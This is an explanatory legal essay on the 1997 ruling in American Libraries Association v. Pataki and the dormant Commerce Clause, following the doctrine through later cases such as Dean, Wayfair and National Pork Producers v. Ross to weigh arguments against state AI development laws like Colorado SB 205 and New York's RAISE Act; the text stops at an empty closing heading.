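# American Libraries Association v. Pataki and dormant Commerce Clause challenges to state AI laws

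## What did the court decide in American Libraries Association v. Pataki, and why?

In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a 1997 case on how far one state may regulate the internet, Judge Loretta Preska of the federal trial court in Manhattan blocked a New York law that made it a felony to send minors certain sexual material by computer. She found that the law likely violated the Constitution's protection of commerce between the states. Since 2025, Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) have argued along similar lines against state rules on artificial intelligence (AI) development, and the same claim has appeared in lawsuits.

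### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce "among the several States" but does not expressly forbid states to interfere with it. Courts inferred that limit by "[r]eading between the Constitution's lines," as the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) put it in a case about pork sales, and lawyers call it the dormant Commerce Clause. Open Casebook's *Dormant Commerce Clause* compares it to preemption, in which valid federal law displaces state law, except that courts can strike down a state law under the dormant Commerce Clause even if Congress has passed no law on the subject.

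A state law most plainly violates the dormant Commerce Clause when it discriminates, treating out-of-state businesses worse than the state's own. Courts nearly always strike down such laws unless the state can justify the difference by something other than economic protectionism. Judge Preska did not find discrimination in New York's law, which applied to New Yorkers and outsiders alike.

For neutral laws, courts use the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* An Arizona official had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona, although the grower already had packing sheds 31 miles away in Blythe, California. Complying would have required building a plant for about $200,000, and Arizona's only benefit would have been credit for the high-quality fruit. The Supreme Court ruled against Arizona. Stewart (1970) wrote for the Court that an evenhanded law with a legitimate local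 purpose and only incidental effects on interstate commerce stands unless the burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." How much burden a court will tolerate depends on the kind of local interest and on whether the state could serve it as well with less effect elsewhere.

Other cases concern laws that reach past the state line. Preska took her statement of the rule from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Healy v. The Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut made brewers swear that their wholesale prices there were no higher than their lowest prices in the neighboring states. Massachusetts made them post prices a month ahead. A brewer who posted a February price for Massachusetts was therefore also fixing the most it could charge in Connecticut in March, and could price for one market or the other but not for both. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for five members of the Court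 on this point, drew three propositions from earlier decisions:

- A state may not apply its law to "commerce that takes place wholly outside of the State's borders," even if that commerce has effects inside them.
- What counts is the practical effect of the law on conduct elsewhere, whatever the legislature intended.
- A court must also ask how the law would interact with the laws of other states, and what would happen if many or all of them passed one like it.

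The first two are the basis for the extraterritoriality principle, the disputed rule that a state may not regulate commerce wholly outside its borders. The last is the basis for the inconsistent-regulations test, under which a state law is invalid if it exposes an activity to conflicting demands from several states. Blackmun added in a footnote that he meant only to restate the specific concerns of past cases, most of which involved milk or alcohol prices. The Supreme Court has applied neither test in recent decades, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

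### The New York law and the lawsuit

New York added section 235.21(3) to its Penal Law in 1996. *American Libraries Ass'n v. Pataki* (Preska, 1997) describes the crime as intentionally using a computer system to communicate with a minor, knowing that the communication depicted nudity, sexual conduct or sado-masochistic abuse and was "harmful to minors." Material was harmful to minors if, taken as a whole, it appealed to their prurient interest in sex, was patently offensive by the standards of the adult community, and lacked serious literary, artistic, political and scientific value for minors. The crime was a felony with a sentence of one to four years, and it applied even to people who weren't selling anything.

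The statute also provided six defenses. One protected senders whose audience had a scientific, educational, governmental or similar reason to see the material, and another protected companies that merely supplied a connection. The remaining four were for people who had tried to keep minors out:

- by making a reasonable effort to learn a minor's true age, which the minor then defeated
- by taking reasonable and effective steps in good faith to restrict access
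- by requiring a verified credit card, debit account or adult access code
- by labeling material so that blocking software could screen it

In a letter to Governor George Pataki supporting the bill, Westchester County's district attorney cited the case of a Seattle man who had exchanged sexual messages for months with a thirteen-year-old girl in the county.

Fifteen plaintiffs sued Pataki and the state's attorney general, Dennis Vacco. They announced the suit on January 14, 1997, according to the case index in the ACLU's *ALA v. Pataki*. The plaintiffs included library associations, book and magazine publishers, a seller of electronic books, three small internet providers, an artists' website, a group made up mostly of minors, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). They brought one claim under the Commerce Clause and one under the First Amendment, and asked for a preliminary injunction,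 a court order that blocks a law while the case continues. To get it, they had to show irreparable harm and, under the standard Preska applied, that they were likely to win. She heard evidence from April 3 to April 7 and argument on April 22.

She granted the injunction in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* on June 20, the date given in both Open Casebook's *American Libraries Ass'n v. Pataki* and Gunn (1997). Media Coalition, an association whose members were among the plaintiffs, dates the ruling June 23. That cannot be right, because the ACLU's *New York Judge Prohibits State Regulation of Internet* (1997), a press release from the day of the ruling, lists June 23 as an upcoming Supreme Court decision day.

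Preska wrote that the Commerce Clause was enough to support the injunction, and that the free-speech claim should wait for the Supreme Court's decision on the Communications Decency Act, the federal law on which New York had modeled its own. The Court ruled for the challengers in that case, *Reno v. ACLU*, on June 26. Media Coalition also reports that Preska found New York's law overbroad, meaning that it prohibited too much protected speech, but her opinion contains no such holding. New York did not appeal her order, according to Media Coalition.

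### What the judge found about the internet

Preska based her account of the technology on facts both sides had stipulated, the findings of two courts that had already examined the federal act, and declarations by the plaintiffs' witnesses that the state did not challenge.

Internet addresses did not reliably indicate location. They were positions on a network, and most gave no geographic clue. Those that did could be misleading. For example, a law professor in New Jersey still used a guest account at a California university. During her courtroom demonstration, Diane Kovacs, the plaintiffs' expert, received an email from a colleague who thought the message was going to Cincinnati.

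The court found that online publishers could not keep New Yorkers from seeing their material. Anyone who posted a web page made it available everywhere and did not learn which states the visitors came from. A mailing list with no New Yorkers on it could gain one the next day. Geolocation technology, which identifies where a user is, has since put this finding in question.

Messages also crossed state lines in transit. The network split them into packets that might travel by different routes, and it stored copies of popular pages on machines elsewhere. An email from one New Yorker to another could pass through several states.

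The state had argued that the law was aimed only at conduct inside New York. Preska rejected this because the text had no such limit and because the legislative history showed concern about the man in Seattle, whom a purely local law would not have reached. She also reasoned that, because of how messages were routed, users could not be sure a message would stay inside New York. She used the routing finding mainly for this point, which helped bring the case under the Commerce Clause. The three holdings that followed depend little on it.

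### The internet as a highway or railroad

Preska wrote at the start of her opinion that the case depended on finding the right analogy, and she compared the Internet to a highway or railroad, which raises questions about commerce. Commentators on the Supreme Court argument in the federal case had noticed the Justices looking for an analogy too. The candidates there included television, newspapers and the village green, which all raise questions about speech.

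The court first used its comparison of the internet to railroads and highways to answer an objection. The parties had stipulated that the internet was not "exclusively, or even primarily" a means of commercial communication, and several plaintiffs sold nothing. But courts had long treated railroads and highways as instruments of commerce because they carry goods and services, regardless of who is traveling. The internet carried software, music and books, and many people paid for access to it. The dormant Commerce Clause therefore applied to a law regulating the internet, even when the message was a painting that an artist showed for free.

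Second, the analogy gave Preska precedents in which the Supreme Court had barred states from separately regulating parts of the transport system. Those precedents support her last holding, but the analogy gives less support to the other two. It does not imply that states can make no rules for the internet, since they can make rules for roads. The Supreme Court had spoken of "phases" of national commerce that need a single regulator, in cases about matters like railroad rates, train lengths and mudguards. Preska extended the idea to the internet as a whole.

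### New York's law in other states

Preska first held that New York had projected its law into the rest of the country. One witness, the artist Rudolf Kinsky, had taken several images off his web page because he feared prosecution. If he lived in California and wanted to show his work to a buyer in Oregon, Preska wrote, he could not use his page without risking a felony charge in New York, because he could not keep New Yorkers from viewing it. California might prefer freer expression, but New York's policy would override that preference. Preska read *Healy* and its predecessors to make such projection a per se violation, so she did not need to weigh what the law achieved.

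The holding depends on the finding that publishers could not exclude New Yorkers. If Kinsky could block them from his page, the sale from California to Oregon would fall outside the New York law. The statute's text would still have no territorial limit, and its supporters wanted it to reach strangers in other states who wrote to children in New York. That reach alone does not violate the principle in *Healy*, because a message from Seattle to Westchester is not commerce wholly outside New York. The holding's legal premise has also weakened. NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023) reports that all nine Justices in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* rejected an "almost per se" rule against laws with practical effects in other states.

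### Burdens and benefits

Preska held in the alternative that the law failed Pike balancing. She accepted that protecting children was a legitimate aim but found that this section did little to advance it. The section could not reach material from abroad, where nearly half of internet communications originated, according to the court in the federal case. Prosecuting people in other states whose only contact with New York was online would be hard in practice. Other statutes already covered obscenity, child pornography and the luring of minors, and the plaintiffs had not challenged the section on luring. The state argued that its new law applied only to pictures. Preska rejected that reading, which would have excluded the Seattle man's conduct because he had sent text.

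The most telling evidence on this side came from the state's own witness, Michael McCartney, an investigator for the attorney general. In more than 600 hours of work on online crime, he had come across two apparent cases of indecent material, other than child pornography, being sent to minors. In one, both people turned out to be adults. In the other, he never established who in the household had sent the messages. The attorney general had not prosecuted anyone under the law, but the law was less than a year old, so the lack of prosecutions is weaker evidence than it would be for an older law.

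Preska weighed these benefits against what she called an extreme burden. People would avoid anything close to a vaguely defined felony, and communities had at various times considered *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* and *The Color Purple* indecent. A library director testified about being afraid of arrest. The law's defenses did little to reduce the burden, because the courts in the federal case had found age checks and similar measures too expensive for many speakers. Preska applied that conclusion to New York's law, while acknowledging that the two laws' defenses were not identical.

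More of this holding would survive without the finding that publishers could not exclude New Yorkers. The evidence that the law achieved little has almost nothing to do with geography, since it rests on McCartney's testimony, the overlap with other statutes and the volume of foreign material. But a publisher in Ohio who could screen out New Yorkers, or check ages only for them, would bear a much smaller burden than the one Preska weighed. Speakers in New York would still censor themselves, but that is mostly an injury to speech, and she had put the speech claim aside. Pike balancing concerns the burden on interstate commerce, so a court would have to measure that burden again.

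### One set of rules for the whole country

In her last and broadest holding, Preska described the internet as an area of commerce that must be a "national preserve," in which only Congress may legislate. She relied on Supreme Court cases on transport. In 1886 the Court barred Illinois from setting rates for interstate rail journeys. In 1945 it struck down an Arizona limit of 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars per train, which forced railroads to break up trains in Texas or New Mexico and reassemble them in California. In 1959 it struck down an Illinois rule requiring contoured mudguards on trucks, which conflicted with an Arkansas rule requiring straight ones.

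Preska thought internet users were worse off than truckers or train engineers, who could go around Illinois or change equipment at the border. People posting online could not avoid a state or send it a different version, so they had to obey the strictest state's law or not post. Passing the same statute in all fifty states would not have solved the problem, because what was "harmful to minors" depended on community standards. *Angels in America*, a play about homosexuality and AIDS, had won two Tony awards and a Pulitzer Prize in New York, but a production in Charlotte, North Carolina, led the county commission to vote to end public funding for arts groups that staged such work. A teacher who quoted the play in an online discussion for high school students could not know which community's standard applied.

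This argument also depends on the finding that publishers could not exclude a state or tailor content for it. Once they can do either, differences between states mean that publishers must learn and follow several sets of rules, as national businesses do in many fields. Community standards still vary across the country, but that variation no longer forces every publisher to meet the strictest one.

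The holding's second weakness is that none of the state internet laws Preska listed made it impossible to obey another. Georgia had banned certain anonymous communication and Oklahoma had banned material harmful to minors, and a person could obey both. Arkansas and Illinois, by contrast, had made demands on truckers that no single mudguard could satisfy. Preska was describing a risk of conflict, which she thought was enough for a new medium that few laws yet covered.

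### The ruling's authority over other courts

A federal district court's decision settles the dispute between the parties, but it does not bind other courts or even other judges of the same court. Those judges can follow its reasoning if they find it persuasive. New York did not appeal the decision in *Pataki*, so the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind federal trial judges in New York, never ruled on the case.

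A preliminary injunction also settles less than a final judgment. Preska formally decided only that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed, though she wrote in places as if the matter were closed. She barred prosecutions "until further Order of this Court." Within New York, the order bound the governor and the attorney general, and Preska explained that it would also bind the 62 district attorneys who would bring most of the cases, once they had notice of it.

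On the day of the New York ruling, a federal judge in Georgia also ruled against that state's internet law. Ann Beeson, who had argued the New York case for the ACLU, said the two decisions meant that legislators in the other 48 states should "keep their hands off the Internet," although neither order applied to them. Her colleague Chris Hansen thought the New York ruling might matter more to business than to civil liberties, because legislatures were nearly done regulating internet "sin" and had begun to regulate internet business.

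## How much of the ruling survives geolocation and National Pork Producers v. Ross?

In the seven years after the New York ruling, three federal appeals courts adopted much of its reasoning. All three cases concerned laws against giving minors sexual material online. Each court also found a First Amendment violation, so the state would have lost even without the Commerce Clause claim.

### Appeals courts that followed *Pataki*

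In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Johnson* (1999), the Tenth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against a New Mexico law that made it a misdemeanor to send depictions of nudity or sexual conduct to a minor by computer. The state argued that the law covered only messages to a single recipient whom the sender knew to be a minor. Judge Anderson, writing for the court, found no such limit in the text and noted that, on the state's reading, a person could lawfully send the material to two minors at once. In *PSINet, Inc. v. Chapman* (2004), a divided Fourth Circuit affirmed a judgment against Virginia's version of the law in an opinion by Judge James Spencer. Judge Paul Niemeyer dissented. He saw no Commerce Clause violation and thought that inexpensive technology already allowed sites to keep minors out without silencing adults.

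The Vermont case matters most for New York because the Second Circuit, which covers both states, decided it. One plaintiff ran a website from Connecticut that offered information on sexuality, much of it for people with disabilities, and drew about 25,000 visitors a month. Walker (2003), in *American Booksellers Foundation v. Dean*, reasoned that someone in Connecticut who posts material for other people in Connecticut must assume that a Vermonter may see it, and so must obey Vermont's law. He called this a per se violation and did not apply *Pike* balancing. The decision supported *Pataki*'s first holding with precedent that is binding in New York.

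Walker also noticed a problem with the comparison to *Healy*, the beer-pricing case. A beer sale in Massachusetts takes place entirely outside Connecticut, but a website is available in Vermont even if no Vermonter visits it, so Vermont has a stronger interest in it. He relied instead on the danger of inconsistent state laws, and he thought courts would soon place the internet among the subjects that need a single national rule. The trial judge had found that publishers still had difficulty limiting their sites to adults or to certain states.

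*State Regulation of Online Behavior* (Goldsmith and Volokh, 2023) found that courts followed *Pataki* mainly in cases on sexual material. In one exception, a federal judge in California relied partly on the Commerce Clause in 2017 to rule against a law restricting the publication of legislators' home addresses. One of the two authors had represented the blogger who sued.

### Courts that asked whether firms could sort users by state

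Other courts considered whether the company could comply in one state without changing its service elsewhere. In a 2014 case, CNN argued that the Commerce Clause barred California from making it caption online videos for deaf viewers, because CNN.com was a single national site run from Georgia. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument because CNN already served different home pages to visitors from different countries and had not explained why it couldn't offer captions only to Californians.

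*Online Merchants Guild v. Cameron* (2021) concerned Kentucky's limit on price increases during emergencies. Amazon required outside sellers to set one national price and did not let them withhold sales from particular states, so a seller who cut a price for Kentucky had to cut it everywhere. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law because Amazon's own rules caused this effect. No one in the case disputed that Amazon could have allowed state-by-state pricing.

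Goldsmith and Volokh collect similar rulings from two of the circuits that had followed *Pataki*. In 2007 the Second Circuit upheld Connecticut's rules on gift cards sold online, partly because sellers could identify Connecticut buyers by their billing addresses. A year later the Tenth Circuit upheld Kansas's limits on online payday loans, since a lender would generally know whether the borrower or the borrower's bank was in Kansas. These cases are easier for a state than *Pataki* was, because a lender has to learn something about each customer, while an artist with a free web page may know nothing about its visitors.

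The Supreme Court gave this approach some support in *South Dakota v. Wayfair, Inc.* (2018). South Dakota required large online retailers with no premises in the state to collect its sales tax. The retailers objected to the burden of dealing with thousands of taxing jurisdictions, but the Court overruled a 1992 decision that would have protected them. It acknowledged that the burden could be serious for small firms, but expected affordable software to reduce it. It also credited South Dakota for exempting small sellers and paying for compliance software. The Court left *Pike* balancing to the lower courts, so *Wayfair* makes software relevant to the burden but doesn't settle how much it counts outside tax law.

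### The dispute over geolocation

Goldsmith and Volokh argue that the validity of a state internet law should generally depend on whether a service can determine, reliably and cheaply, which state a user is in. A service that can do this can either apply that state's law to that user or refuse to serve the state, the same choice a national retailer with physical stores faces. As evidence, they point to companies that already tailor their services by location for their own reasons. Netflix varies its catalog by country because of licensing, gambling sites admit only players in places where the sites are allowed to operate, and advertisers pay to reach particular neighborhoods.

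Goldsmith and Volokh accept several limits on their argument. Users can disguise their location, so a law that requires perfect exclusion burdens a firm more than one that requires only reasonable efforts. Small companies may have a good claim under *Pike* where large ones do not. And some laws have effects that a firm cannot confine to one state. Goldsmith and Volokh imagine a social network that bars people with criminal records from certain areas, and a Wisconsin law that requires it to let Wisconsin users with records talk to everyone. Users in Iowa would then meet people whom the network meant to exclude. They think this law would probably stand, but concede that it is closer to the price cases like *Healy*.

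David Post replied in the same law review with *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2023). He accepted that locating users is now easy, but argued that the hard part is finding out what each jurisdiction's law requires. Suppose someone in Bethesda, Maryland, posts a job advertisement that asks for a photograph and tells Scientologists not to apply, and someone in Petaluma, California, wants to read it. The platform can use geolocation to identify which laws to look up, but it still has to work out what they require and how they apply to the advertisement. The United States had 3,031 county governments, 19,495 municipal governments and 16,253 township governments in 2017, and any of them might have a relevant rule.

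Post's other main objection is that relying on geolocation burdens small businesses. A lemonade stand in Massachusetts has to follow only local law unless it chooses to expand, but a lemonade seller's website is available everywhere from its first day. The owner must therefore pay for geolocation to stay out of other states' markets, which Post calls "pay-not-to-play." In a shorter version on The Volokh Conspiracy, he used the example of Howard Schultz's Seattle coffee shop, which could have ignored a strict Colorado coffee-labeling law because it sold nothing there.

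Preska found in *Pataki* that publishers had no way to keep New Yorkers out, and Goldsmith and Volokh are right that this is no longer true for most commercial services. Because these services can block a state, the burden any one state can impose is roughly limited to the cost of blocking it plus the business lost there. The cost of blocking is small for a large company that already uses location data.

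Post shows that the ceiling is less helpful than it looks when many states regulate at once. A publisher who wants to block only the states with burdensome laws must first identify those states, which requires the legal research that blocking was supposed to avoid. The publisher could instead serve only its home state, but would lose the national audience that made the internet worth using.

Post is less convincing when he claims that geolocation has increased the burden of state laws. A publisher in 1997 had just as many laws to learn and could not escape any of them by blocking a state. Publishers were protected because courts were willing to strike those laws down. Geolocation gave them the further option of blocking, and their burden would grow only if courts withdrew that protection in response. Post's argument also has no obvious limit, since online businesses already deal with differing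 state laws on libel, privacy and consumer protection. Goldsmith and Sykes (2001) warned in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that the logic of *Pataki* would threaten nearly every state regulation of internet communications, and a rule that treats the number of jurisdictions as the injury would do the same.

### The pork case

Post published his reply shortly before the Supreme Court decided *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* in May 2023. California's Proposition 12 banned in-state sales of whole pork from breeding pigs confined too closely to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, or from those pigs' immediate offspring. The ban applied wherever the pigs lived, and California imports almost all of its pork. Two farm groups sued. They conceded that the law treated California and out-of-state farmers alike, but argued that it controlled farming in other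 states and failed *Pike* balancing.

The lower courts had dismissed *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, so the justices had allegations but no trial evidence. According to Rose (2024), the groups that sued alleged that rebuilding pig housing would cost $290 million to $348 million and that production costs would rise 9.2 percent at the farm level. They also alleged that most farmers would have to comply even if they sold little in California, because processors cut up each pig and sell the parts in different states.

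All nine justices rejected the proposed rule against laws that control commerce elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for five of them, reinterpreted *Healy* and its predecessors as cases about discrimination, in which a state had tried to take away the price advantages of out-of-state sellers or consumers. He pointed out that many state laws, perhaps most, affect behavior in other states, and gave ordinary tax, environmental and injury laws as examples. Chief Justice John Roberts and the three justices who joined his partial dissent agreed that precedent did not support a per se rule. Denning (2023), in a paper titled *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, concluded that extraterritoriality no longer existed as a separate part of the dormant Commerce Clause.

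Gorsuch relied on *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978) to answer the burden argument. In that case, the Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running gas stations in the state, even though all the affected companies were from out of state and some threatened to leave. It reasoned that the Commerce Clause does not protect a company's preferred way of organizing a retail business. Gorsuch wrote that pork producers had at least as much choice as the oil companies, since they could give all their pigs more room, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. If some left, other out-of-state producers could replace them, and interstate commerce as a whole would not necessarily suffer. Only three other justices joined this part of his opinion.

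The justices divided on *Pike* as follows.

| Proposition | Justices | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint did not show a substantial burden on interstate commerce | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan | 4 |
| The complaint plausibly alleged a substantial burden | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | 5 |
| Courts cannot weigh these economic costs against moral and health benefits | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett | 3 |
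| Courts can carry out *Pike* balancing, even for neutral laws | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Sotomayor, Kagan | 6 |

Five justices saw a substantial burden and six thought courts could balance it against the law's benefits, but California won because only the Roberts group held both views. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the burden was substantial but impossible to weigh against humane treatment of animals. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan accepted balancing but did not think the producers had shown enough of a burden to require it. The Roberts group would have vacated the judgment and sent the case back for the Ninth Circuit to decide whether the producers had stated a claim under *Pike*, rather than striking down Proposition 12.

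Lower courts need a single rule from the split decision in *Ross*. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, by Goldsmith and Volokh, argues that the four-justice opinion on the burden controls, because a split decision stands for the narrowest ground among the justices who supported the result. If so, an internet company cannot challenge a state law for disrupting its preference for a uniform national service. That reading is reasonable for lower courts, but it is a shaky prediction of what the Supreme Court would do, because five justices thought the costs the pork producers alleged were a substantial burden.

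The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) takes a stricter view of *Pike*, under which future challengers must allege discrimination before a court applies the balancing test. The votes do not support that view, since six justices defended balancing for neutral laws. Gorsuch also acknowledged that the Court had left room for such challenges, and Denning counts a solid majority for *Pike* as an independent test. In practice, though, *Ross* has helped states. Rose reports that by 2024 the Sixth Circuit and several district courts had used it to reject challenges to state laws.

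### What *Ross* left open

A state still may not be able to regulate a transaction with no connection to it. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the Court struck down an Illinois corporate takeover law that could block a deal between people with no connection to Illinois. Gorsuch distinguished that case in *Ross* because Proposition 12 applied only to pork sold in California. He also noted that other parts of the Constitution, including the Due Process Clause, limit a state's reach. An internet law that applied to a message between Oregon and California, with no recipient in the regulating state, would be open to the same objection.

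Price control is another exception, and the Eighth Circuit applied it in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025). Minnesota had banned excessive price increases on certain generic drugs sold in the state. The law could penalize a manufacturer for the price it charged a wholesaler even if both were elsewhere, as long as the drug later reached a patient in Minnesota. The court upheld a preliminary injunction because Minnesota was controlling the price of sales wholly outside its borders. Gorsuch had described the old price cases as discrimination cases, and Minnesota's law did not obviously favor local firms, so another court could read *Ross* differently. Still, *Ellison* shows that part of the extraterritoriality principle survives in at least one circuit. It helps a challenger only if the state regulates the out-of-state sale itself, because a law that merely makes out-of-state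 work more expensive is closer to Proposition 12.

*Ross* also left in place the cases on trucks and trains, which the justices treated as examples of *Pike* balancing. Goldsmith and Volokh argue that those cases protect the means of transport, whose online equivalents are cables and technical protocols, and that most internet laws regulate what people send. On their reading, Preska's comparison of the internet to a highway does not bring every online service under those cases. This seems right for a law like New York's, which punished certain messages and did not regulate the network.

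The sources disagree about how Ross affects challenges based on conflicting state laws. Goldsmith and Volokh doubt that a separate test for inconsistent regulations survives, because Gorsuch surveyed the doctrine without mentioning one. The Congressional Research Service says the justices did not decide how to treat state laws that impose conflicting requirements. It is safer to treat the question as open, because no other state's law conflicted with Proposition 12 in Ross.

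### Where *Pataki*'s three holdings stand

Preska's holding that New York had projected its law into other states has lost its factual and legal support. Most publishers can now exclude a state, and a law is no longer invalid merely because it affects commerce elsewhere. *Dean* still binds trial judges in New York until the Second Circuit or the Supreme Court displaces it, but Walker's opinion relied on a reading of *Healy* that the Supreme Court has since rejected and on a finding about technology that is more than twenty years old. The part of Preska's holding that remains is narrow. Under the Commerce Clause, New York probably still could not punish an artist in California for showing a picture only to people in Oregon, but it could probably punish a man in Seattle for what he sends to a child in Westchester.

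The *Pike* holding has survived better, since six justices in *Ross* endorsed the test. A challenger must still show a substantial burden, and would need evidence of what it costs to locate users, learn the law and comply. Post's points about small publishers are relevant to that burden. Even if a challenger showed one, three justices in *Ross* would not weigh business costs against the welfare of pigs, and they might also refuse to weigh them against the protection of children. Preska's evidence that New York's law achieved little would matter only if the court reached the balancing stage.

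Preska's view that age checks are too expensive has also weakened. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires certain pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that smartphones and instant streaming had let adolescents access sexual videos with an ease unimaginable when the Court decided *Reno v. ACLU*, the 1997 case on the federal internet decency law. The Court decided only a First Amendment question, so *Paxton* does not establish how much burden on interstate commerce is too much. But the decision makes it harder for a court to rely on facts about the internet from the 1990s, as Preska could.

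The holding that the internet is a national preserve, closed to state legislation, has survived least. Walker's prediction of a single national rule did not come true. Courts have let states regulate online gift cards, loans, captions and prices, and *Wayfair* let them tax online sales even though their tax rules vary greatly. A challenger could still argue that two states' laws conflict, but would have to explain why the company cannot follow each law in its own state. That is difficult if a website can show different pages in Ohio and Vermont, but easier if a product has to be the same everywhere, as the mudguards on an interstate truck did in 1959.

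## How strong is Perault and Ramaswamy's argument against state AI development rules?

AI may bring back the problem of a product that has to be the same everywhere, since a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) relied heavily on this problem to argue against state rules on AI development. Perault is a16z's head of AI policy, and Ramaswamy is its chief legal and policy officer. The firm invests in startups, so it has a financial interest in the question. Perault said in a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* that the firm had also supported the federal moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in the summer of 2025.

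### The argument

Perault and Ramaswamy would leave rules for the national AI market to Congress and have each state deal with harmful local uses, such as fraud and discrimination. In their view, states do not gain the power to act in Congress's place if it does nothing. They accept that few AI proposals discriminate against outsiders, so they rely mainly on *Pike* balancing and partly on the extraterritoriality principle.

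Perault and Ramaswamy argue that the costs of these laws extend well beyond the state that passes them. Developers everywhere would have to write safety protocols, test their models and pay for audits. Large companies already have the staff for this, but many startups do not have even one lawyer. According to a study they cite, profits fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones after Europe's privacy law took effect. They add that a small developer forced to study catastrophic harms might neglect more routine safety problems.

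They also doubt that the laws do much good. A malicious developer could complete all the required procedures and still sell something harmful.

Finally, Perault and Ramaswamy respond to *Ross*, in which pork producers could leave California, keep a separate supply for it, or raise their prices. They argue that small AI developers often lack these options because they cannot guarantee that a model will stay out of a state, cannot write a safety assessment that covers only one state, and cannot raise the price of a free product.

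Perault and Ramaswamy's conclusion is more modest than this reasoning might suggest. They wrote that many state AI bills "risk crossing that line" and that states could still regulate harmful uses. They also made two mistakes about *Ross*. They wrote that a majority found the burden insufficient, but only four justices did. They also wrote that the Roberts group would have invalidated California's law, but it would have sent the case back.

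Neither their essay nor a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a later discussion with three appellate lawyers, names *Pataki*, but Perault and Ramaswamy's reasoning is similar. They quote the *Healy* rule that Preska applied, and their claim that developers cannot keep a model out of New York serves the same purpose as her finding that publishers could not exclude New Yorkers. Paul Mezzina, one of the lawyers, said that courts had moved away from rulings like *Dean*, the Vermont case, as technology for locating users improved. He expected courts to ask whether a state AI law reaches only companies that direct their conduct toward the state.

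### What the three laws require

The first of Perault and Ramaswamy's three examples was Colorado's SB 205, a law on algorithmic discrimination, which they said had no provision limiting it to conduct or sales in the state. This is only partly right. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines a developer as "a person doing business in this state" who develops or substantially modifies an AI system, and a consumer as a Colorado resident. It covers decisions with a significant effect on a consumer's access to things like jobs, loans and housing. A developer in Washington State that does no business in Colorado is therefore outside the law.

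The definition of a developer limits which companies the law covers, but not which of their activities. A Seattle company with one client in Denver counts as a developer, and the definition does not limit its duties to the system that client uses. The software industry group BSA (2024) proposed fixing this by covering only developers that make a system available for use in Colorado.

Allon Kedem, another lawyer in a16z's discussion, thought a state would be vulnerable if it regulated a company's conduct elsewhere just because the company was registered to do business in the state. But he also noted that, to avoid a constitutional problem, courts may read a law with no stated territorial reach as covering only products sold or used in the state. Preska refused to narrow New York's law this way. A court could more easily narrow Colorado's statute, which already defines consumers as residents.

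The second example, California's AB 1018, was still a bill when Perault and Ramaswamy wrote. It proposed requiring developers to test their systems for disparate impacts and undergo outside audits. The text had no territorial limit, so they warned that a Washington developer could be liable even if it never did business in California. That reading is possible, but a court could narrow the text as Kedem described, and the Due Process Clause bars a state from punishing people who have no connection to it. They also cited an official estimate that the bill could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that estimate was for California's own local agencies, so it is weak evidence of the burden on interstate commerce.

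New York's RAISE Act, the third example, has changed considerably since the essay. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the original bill applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Few startups spend that much on a model, so the argument about small developers was already weak when Perault and Ramaswamy made it.

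The amendment to New York's RAISE Act further weakened Perault and Ramaswamy's argument. It reserved the heaviest duties for "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. In *Wayfair*, the Supreme Court counted South Dakota's exemption for small sellers in the state's favor, and New York could similarly cite its lighter treatment of startups.

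Startups still have two arguments against the RAISE Act. The first is that a startup that trains a frontier model has some duties under the law even if its revenue is below $500 million. The second is that startups that build products on large companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would suffer if those companies stopped releasing them. But a challenger would need evidence that a large company would stop releasing these models to avoid publishing protocols and reporting incidents. The argument about startups fits Colorado's law better, because that law's definition of a developer has no revenue threshold.

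Perault and Ramaswamy also feared that New York could stop a Washington developer from releasing an open-source model at all. They based this on the original text of New York's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the legislature has since repealed and replaced that text. Legislators took much of the new text from California's law on frontier models, so a developer can probably satisfy both states with much the same documents. This makes it harder to argue that the two states impose conflicting demands.

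In *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, Vanderbilt law student Thomas Farlow makes a different argument about the combined effect of state laws. He thinks a patchwork could halt AI development, and that courts would almost certainly find such a burden excessive. But under *Pike*, courts weigh the burden of the law being challenged. Under *Healy*, they must also consider what would happen if many states passed a similar law, but if those states all copied New York's reporting rules, a developer could reuse most of its paperwork.

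### Chatbots, training and pork

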